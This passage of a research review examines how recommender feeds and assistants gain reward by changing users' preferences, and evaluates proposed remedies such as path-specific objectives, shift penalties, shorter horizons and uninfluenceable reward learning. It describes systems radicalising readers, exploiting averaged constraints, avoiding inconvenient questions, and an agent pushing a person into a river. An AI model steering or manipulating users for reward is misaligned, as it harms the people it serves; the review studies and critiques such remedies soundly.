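Kanwal and Tran propose setting limits on the system instead of searching for the right judge. Under their "constructive alignment", a system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. The last section covered three of them: a limit on how far her preferences move from a baseline, a limit on how dissatisfied she is at the end, and a rule against making her factual beliefs less accurate. The fourth limits conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values. The fifth requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

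These constraints can treat Bob and Diana differently because they use information that the table of Bob's scores leaves out. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. The limit on final dissatisfaction protects Derek, because he hates being a poet, but it doesn't protect Bob, who ends up delighted.

The limit on divergence from a baseline applies to averages, and a system could exploit that. Suppose natural Bob is at 0, the conspiracy theorist is at 1, the baseline is inaction, and Bob's average position may never exceed 0.1. The system can satisfy this limit by picking one Bob in ten at random and showing him conspiracy theories at every step. If it estimates well-being by adding up people's current scores, doing so raises its estimate. Over ten steps, a converted Bob produces 800 points and an unconverted one 100, so the average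 rises from 100 to 170. The total divergence over those steps is 1, so a limit on the total would reduce the number of conversions only if it were below 1. A limit on each person's divergence would prevent this strategy, but it would also prevent the trainer from energising Diana in one go.

The limit on inner conflict has a similar flaw. Alice's cravings conflicted with her goal of eating better, and her assistant could reduce the conflict either by helping her resist the cravings or by weakening the goal. Kanwal and Tran want immediate choices to support people's deeper commitments, but their formula measures only how much the two conflict, so it counts both outcomes as improvements.

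If the baseline is inaction and the limit on divergence is zero, Kanwal and Tran's proposal comes close to constrained real-time reward and is also too cautious. Generous limits permit more unwanted influence. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance. This is useful because a company could make the trade-off differently for a chemistry tutor and a companion chatbot, but it would still need to decide which changes are good.

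### Lock-in when the world moves

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, studies the opposite danger, that an assistant will keep people as they are. In its basic model, V is the user's values, M is the assistant's model of them, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present surroundings. All three are positions in the same space. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, they change at the rates

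dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V) and

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its model of her, w is how fast she learns from her surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. Because M is built from her past, the assistant pulls her backwards. If E moves at a steady speed v, her distance behind it settles at

v(α + λ)/(λw).

At the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user ends up 40 steps behind the world, compared with 20 if the assistant exerted no pull on her. The paper proves that in this model a stronger pull always increases the combined error of user and assistant.

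She may not notice that the assistant is holding her back. In the paper's model, people use the assistant less when it misunderstands them, but its estimate of her stays 10 steps behind her however hard it pulls. She therefore has no more reason to abandon an assistant that holds her back than one that doesn't. The paper calls this a "trust trap".

The lag follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the assistant can only pull people towards their past and E is by definition where they ought to be. The paper calls α "alignment strength" but notes that "influence" would also describe it. The result is best read as a measure of how much harm lock-in could do if assistants work this way, and doesn't establish that they do.

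The proposed remedy is *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant pulls less when the user's values are far from E and returns to normal once she has caught up. This requires the assistant to know E, and in effect makes E the privileged standard for judging the user's values. Suppose conspiracy theories become the norm in Bob's town and believing them makes life there easier. Under the model, Bob's scepticism would count as a failure to adapt, and the assistant would stop supporting his old values just when he most needed support. The paper says that it makes no ethical judgement about E and that resisting society may sometimes be a moral necessity, but its formula cannot identify those times.

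Faster updating can reduce lock-in without requiring anyone to know E. If λ rises from 0.1 to 1, the user's lag falls from 40 steps to 22, close to what it would be without the assistant. But always following the user's latest preferences is how Bob's assistant got him into trouble, so faster updating doesn't reduce the risk of steering. The model can't test for that risk because its assistant doesn't maximise a reward and so has no incentive to change her.

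### Helping people without a theory

Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI system might still make acceptable trade-offs without being optimal by any agreed standard. People routinely help one another without a general theory of whose preferences count, usually in ways both sides find acceptable. Societies also make collective decisions, even though voting theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one might want.

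This is a good reply to the claim that a system must have the correct objective before it can help at all, but it is less reassuring about systems that pursue an objective as hard as they can. A friend helping Alice to eat better might let her have cake on her birthday and object if she gave up vegetables in March. The friend doesn't search thousands of possible conversations for the one that leaves Alice most satisfied, and can change course if Alice's sister says that something seems wrong. Carroll and colleagues also assume for most of their analysis that designers care only about the user's welfare. They expect commercial pressure to make matters worse, whereas Alice's friend doesn't earn more when she stops worrying about her health.

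## Ways to remove or penalise the incentive to change users

Engineers can try to limit a system's influence on people without first settling whose preferences should count. They might want the system to gain nothing by changing the user, or to lose something by changing her, or they might want her not to change at all. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) distinguishes a system with no intention of affecting something from one that tries not to influence it or tries to keep it constant.

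Suppose the council plans to close the school that our reader's child attends. If she reads about the plan, she will follow education news for months. A feed that gains nothing from changing her interests will show her the story if she is likely to click on it today, and her interests will change as a side effect. A feed that is penalised whenever it changes her interests has a reason to leave the story out. If a neighbour tells her about the closure, her interests will change despite the penalty. To keep them as they were, the feed would have to counteract the neighbour's influence, perhaps by showing her more celebrity news.

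Most people would choose the feed that gains nothing from changing her. But having no incentive to mislead her doesn't give that feed a reason to protect her from a false story about the school.

### Shorter horizons

The simplest way to stop a system from benefiting from later changes in a user is to leave later rewards out of its training, which makes it "myopic". Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping systems myopic for this reason, but other researchers have described myopic systems that still have an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon, the period over which a system's rewards are counted.

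A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten articles to turn someone against the council, a feed trained with a horizon of five articles can't complete that change within its horizon.

A longer horizon also gives the system more reason to influence users, because it has more time to make up for what it loses at first. In the earlier example, a feed had to show our reader ten unpopular items before she began clicking more, and this raised her total clicks only if at least 17 items counted.

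However, a longer horizon can also discourage influence, because the system then takes later losses into account. Suppose our reader clicks 60% of clickbait headlines and 40% of honest ones. After one clickbait story she trusts the feed less, and both rates halve, to 30% and 20%. A myopic feed shows her clickbait both before and after she loses trust, because clickbait is always more likely to be clicked. Over ten articles it gets 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3 expected clicks, while honest headlines would have brought 4. The short horizon causes the harm in this example, and according to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

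With these numbers, a horizon of ten would discourage both clickbait and the campaign of unpopular items. That works only because clickbait quickly loses the reader's trust. If the reader took 50 articles to lose trust, any horizon up to 50 would favour clickbait and any horizon of 17 or more would favour the campaign, so every horizon would encourage at least one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove all incentives for influence, and that the best length depends on the application.

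A designer also has to make sure that the horizon is as short as intended. Copying successful learners or choosing between models by A/B test can restore the incentive to pursue later rewards. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, didn't work in their toy feed.

### Giving no credit for changes in the user

A system could plan far ahead but get no credit for rewards that come from changing the user. Farquhar and colleagues designed a method that does this for what they call *delicate state*, meaning any part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. Something is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for. For example, it may be unethical to rank people's political views, or illegal for a system to push a market price in a chosen direction. Something is *manipulable* if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily turn out badly. A user's political beliefs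 are plausibly both. They call everything else *robust state*, which might include the bandwidth used by the videos a user watches.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the things that the system can affect into delicate state, Z, and robust state, S.
2. Choose a default action, ā, and forecast how Z would develop after it.
3. For each action a that the system could take, work out the total reward as if a had its usual effects on S but Z followed the forecast.
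4. Train the system to choose the action with the highest result.

Ordinary training maximises E[U_a], the expected total reward after action a. The new objective is

E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

where Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been after the default action. It is called a *path-specific objective* because it counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and ignores the rest. In the modified calculation, no path runs from the action through the user's preferences to the reward. By the test that Everitt and colleagues proved, the system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on those preferences.

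Designers can forecast people's interests by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, writing a rule for how interests usually develop, or assuming that interests stay as they are. The forecast must not depend on the action that the system is evaluating, because then the system would again have an incentive to change those interests.

The campaign of ten unpopular items shows what this changes. Under ordinary training, steering our reader earned 0.7H − 5 expected clicks over H items. If the calculation holds her interests fixed, the later items count for only 0.4 clicks each instead of 0.7, and steering earns

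10 × 0.2 + (H − 10) × 0.4 = 0.4H − 2.

Serving the user as she is earns 0.4H clicks over a horizon of H items. Steering her now earns two fewer clicks than that at any horizon of ten items or more, so the designer can discourage steering without shortening the feed's horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too much time and earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the water, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

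An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short route and earns 10. An agent trained with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed. In this agent's calculations, pushing the person doesn't clear the path, so it takes the long route and earns 1.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route, since the path is now clear. In another version, the agent acted at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person out of the way by accident and then took the short route, which raised its average to 1.43 points. It also had no reason to pull anyone out of the water.

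A penalty of 11 points for barging would have solved the problem more directly. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty, as with changes in someone's politics.

### Side effects that remain

Removing the incentive makes people safe only if they are also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare something manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but which you can fumble with or even use as a mallet without opening it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hold them under pressure from many directions, but acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove.

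A reader might not be stable in this sense. The stories that interest her most, given her present views, might also radicalise her. A feed that chose them only because she was likely to click on them today would still radicalise her, even though it was not rewarded for changing her views.

Farquhar and colleagues found side effects of this sort when they tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news feed. They treated readers' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a feed may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then changed the step that copies successful learners so that it scored each learner as if readers still had their original interests, or had the interests they would have developed under a simple rule or a random feed.

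Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued, though, because simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate feed keeps showing them the same topics. Even a random feed caused some drift. Loyalty shifted about as fast as before, as the researchers intended.

That last result depends on treating loyalty as robust, a choice someone might reasonably dispute. It allows the feed to gain from making readers reluctant to leave, which is one way users become easier to serve. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

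Using the method on real people would also be technically difficult. When decisions affect one another over several steps, experiments can't always isolate the effects that travel along only some paths, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also need at least partial measurements of the beliefs or preferences they want to protect. And a system that uses a forecast of a person's preferences as its standard may still serve her badly by following it, as one with the natural-shifts objective did when it encouraged Derek to write poetry.

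### Penalising shifts

A penalty steers the system away from certain changes to users, including some that would otherwise happen as side effects. To apply one before anyone uses a new feed, a company has to predict how the feed would change people and decide which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do both in 2022.

They predict the changes from records of earlier feeds. The records contain the list of items that each user saw at each step and the item she chose, but not her preferences. A neural network takes in her history and outputs a set of probabilities for what her preferences will be at the next step. To check these against the records, the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The probability that a user picks item x is proportional to

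s(x) · e^{β u·x},

where s(x) is how common that kind of item is in the list, u·x is the engagement that the item would get from someone with preferences u, and β is how consistently she picks what she likes. Training adjusts the network until the predicted preferences, put through this rule, make the recorded choices likely.

The researchers can then try out a feed that nobody has used. The network predicts a user's preferences, the new feed produces a list, and the rule picks an item. They add the list and the choice to the user's history and repeat the process. After many steps and many simulated users, they can see how the feed would change people's preferences.

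They also need a baseline, which would ideally be how the user would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody has data on such a user, so they use a feed that picks items at random and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". The name is a bit misleading, because random feeds change people too, as simulations by Jiang and colleagues also found.

To measure how far a feed has moved someone, the researchers take the items that she chose and ask how much they would have appealed to her with different preferences. Write r_now for the engagement she gives an item with her current preferences, r_initial for what she would have given it at the start, and r_random for what she would have given it after using the random feed. The penalised reward is

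r_now − ν₁(r_now − r_initial) − ν₂(r_now − r_random),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. If both are ⅓, this is simply the average of the three engagement values, which matches the equal weights that the researchers used in their experiments.

Suppose an angry story would score 0.9 by our reader's current preferences, 0.1 by her original ones, and 0.2 by those she would have developed under a random feed. Its average is 0.4, so a story that scores 0.5 by all three ranks above it, even though she would currently prefer the angry one.

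Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. The table gives the total value of what each feed showed, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Feed | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
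| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, training over a long horizon raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but the feed's content was worth almost nothing (−0.08) by users' original preferences. The penalty raised that value to 6.21 and lowered engagement to 5.28. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon feed, which few companies would consider slight.

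The improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers judged the feeds by the same measures that the penalty rewards. The table shows that training can find a policy that does well on those measures. Whether such a policy would make users better off depends on whether their original preferences and the random feed are good standards.

The simulation also gave the feed a strong incentive to change users' preferences. The researchers made simulated users choose much more consistently when their preferences lay in one region, so a feed could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. This was a sensible way to test a remedy, since a penalty has little effect when there is no incentive to counter. But it means the experiment can't show how much real feeds gain by shifting preferences.

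The researchers ran the training again using only what the neural network had learned from past data, as a company would have to. The penalised feed again did far better on the sum of the three measures, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised feed. The network estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the feeds correctly but put the unpenalised feed's total at about twice its true value. A company could make a serious mistake if it used such estimates to decide whether a feed was safe enough to release, rather than to choose the safer of two feeds.

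Penalties also discourage changes that people would welcome. The listener's new love of West African guitar music would count against her music service, because she would at first have given those songs low scores. Items that score well on all three measures are also easier to find when the measures agree, so the feed scores better if it keeps her preferences close to where they started. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static. The random-feed term allows only the kind of change that a random feed would produce.

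### Learning that the system cannot influence

A system that is still learning what someone wants can raise its score by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points because it is easier, while success as a doctor is worth 1.

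If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is *riggable*, because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to end up with. A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy can change that expectation.

If the parents always agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks, and the answer only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this *uninfluenceable*. Let h be everything the learner has observed, μ a possible state of the world, and R a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if

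P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The learner can use its observations to update its estimate of which world it is in, but it cannot change which reward function belongs to each world.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should then try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it will be rewarded for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

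The researchers also trained agents in a small grid based on the career example. The money, a stethoscope and the father are each one step from the start, in different directions. The mother is two steps away, and the agent loses 0.1 points for every step. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the riggable agent still walked to her and back before taking the money, because it got full credit for the money only after hearing her answer. It scored 9.5 points, but could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money.

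When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent never asked. Until it had an answer, its training treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the money counted for 5 points instead of 10. The agent took the money for a nominal score of 4.9, but its correct score was −0.1. A chatbot that learns its goals from users could similarly benefit from not asking a question whose likely answer would make its job harder.

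As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written in an envelope if we had never turned the agent on. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write there an hour from now can write its own, but it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope under the counterfactual instruction. In the grid, agents trained on this counterfactual reward went straight to the right object when the answer was certain.

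For a feed, the counterfactual would be what our reader would have wanted if the feed had never run. Estimating that would raise much the same difficulty as choosing a baseline for a penalty. The designers would also have to settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, but being able to correct a system as it runs is an important protection.

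### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies like this one don't transfer to recommendation feeds. These remedies were designed for reward tampering, where the system can't change the correct standard but may corrupt its own estimate of it. A feed's reward function counts clicks correctly, and the feed raises that count without tampering, by changing the reader, who is part of its environment.

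Several of the remedies, including the counterfactual one, also require that the hidden standard does not directly affect what the system observes next. In a feed, the standard is the reader's interests, which determine her clicks, and those clicks make up most of the feed's record. If designers removed the clicks from the record, reinforcement learning could not connect its recommendations with their results.

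Kasirzadeh and Evans think one remedy could be adapted, in which designers build a model of the reader's preferences once and then reward the feed for the engagement the model predicts, whatever she actually does. But the model goes out of date. If she takes up politics for reasons of her own and clicks whenever a political story appears, the feed will still seldom show her one. To update the model safely, the designers would have to separate changes she made herself from those the feed caused, and nobody yet knows how to do this well.

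Path-specific objectives avoid part of this objection. Farquhar and colleagues treat the counterfactual remedy as a special case of their method, whose general version doesn't assume that delicate state can't affect anything else, so it allows a reader's interests to determine her clicks. But the designers still have to forecast how her interests would have developed without the feed's influence, so the harder part of the objection remains.

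### What companies have deployed

Path-specific objectives, shift penalties and uninfluenceable learning were all tested in small simulations in the papers that proposed them, and none of those papers reports using its method in a product. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that recommender developers did not normally model users' preferences explicitly, which makes it unlikely that companies were using methods that depend on such a model without disclosing it. Some companies may have tried since then without publishing the results.

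Companies that have changed how far ahead their systems optimise have mostly lengthened the horizon, as Pinterest did to capture longer-term engagement. A longer horizon can reduce clickbait while increasing the reward for slower kinds of influence. Otherwise, companies mostly leave the problem to users, who can press a button to reject what they don't want or, on some platforms, turn personalisation off.

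Explicit feedback of this kind can separate what a user wants from what she can't resist. It doesn't remove the incentive to change her, because a feed that is rewarded whenever she asks for more of something gains if it can get her to ask more often. Giving the feedback also takes some effort, and Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight she needs for that effort to be worthwhile.

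In one of the paper's examples, a person wants calm music while working. Her favourite singer distracts her, but she listens for longer once one of the singer's songs comes on, so the service earns more by playing them. She can decide whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues, much as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. If she refuses the singer's songs, the service learns that she wants something else, but she goes without music in the meantime.

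Suppose calm music is worth 1 point to her and the singer 0.8. By refusing, she gives up 0.8 points now and gains 0.2 at each later step, so she needs four later steps to make up the loss. In general, where people like her are too few to change what the service plays by default, she will refuse only if her own horizon is longer than

r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value of what she really wants and r_a that of the tempting alternative. With these numbers, the threshold is 5 steps. If the singer were worth 0.95, it would be 20, though she would also lose less by giving in. A user who doesn't look that far ahead ends up listening to whatever suits the service.

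Shirali finds that a small button for expressing disinterest can lower the threshold, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it takes away 0.1 points and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does. She can then press the button and still listen to the singer about half the time, which leaves her with 0.3 points instead of nothing while the service learns. The threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. These results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what is good for them and that the service interprets their signals correctly.

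Services may not give a "not interested" button much weight. In November 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's button might not be enough to change a user's feed, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission also found that the algorithm prioritised viewing time over users' stated wish to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok rejected the findings as inaccurate and said it gives people direct control, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

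If the Commission is right, a user could press the button repeatedly and then undo the effect by watching a video for a few seconds too long. If the feed stopped counting viewing time, it would gain less from her impulses. It could still gain by changing her tastes, because it would still count likes.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms and search engines to let users choose recommendations that don't rely on profiling, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, describes the aim as a feed whose content and order don't depend on the user's online behaviour. Platforms must make this option accessible. In a complaint against YouTube, EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, alleges that the company has made it counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

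Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender treated users differently depending on how easy they were to change. A feed without profiling can't do that, but it can still show everyone whatever gets the most clicks overall, and a company can still use A/B tests to choose between versions of it. Opting out may also come too late to reverse earlier influence, as may have happened in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.
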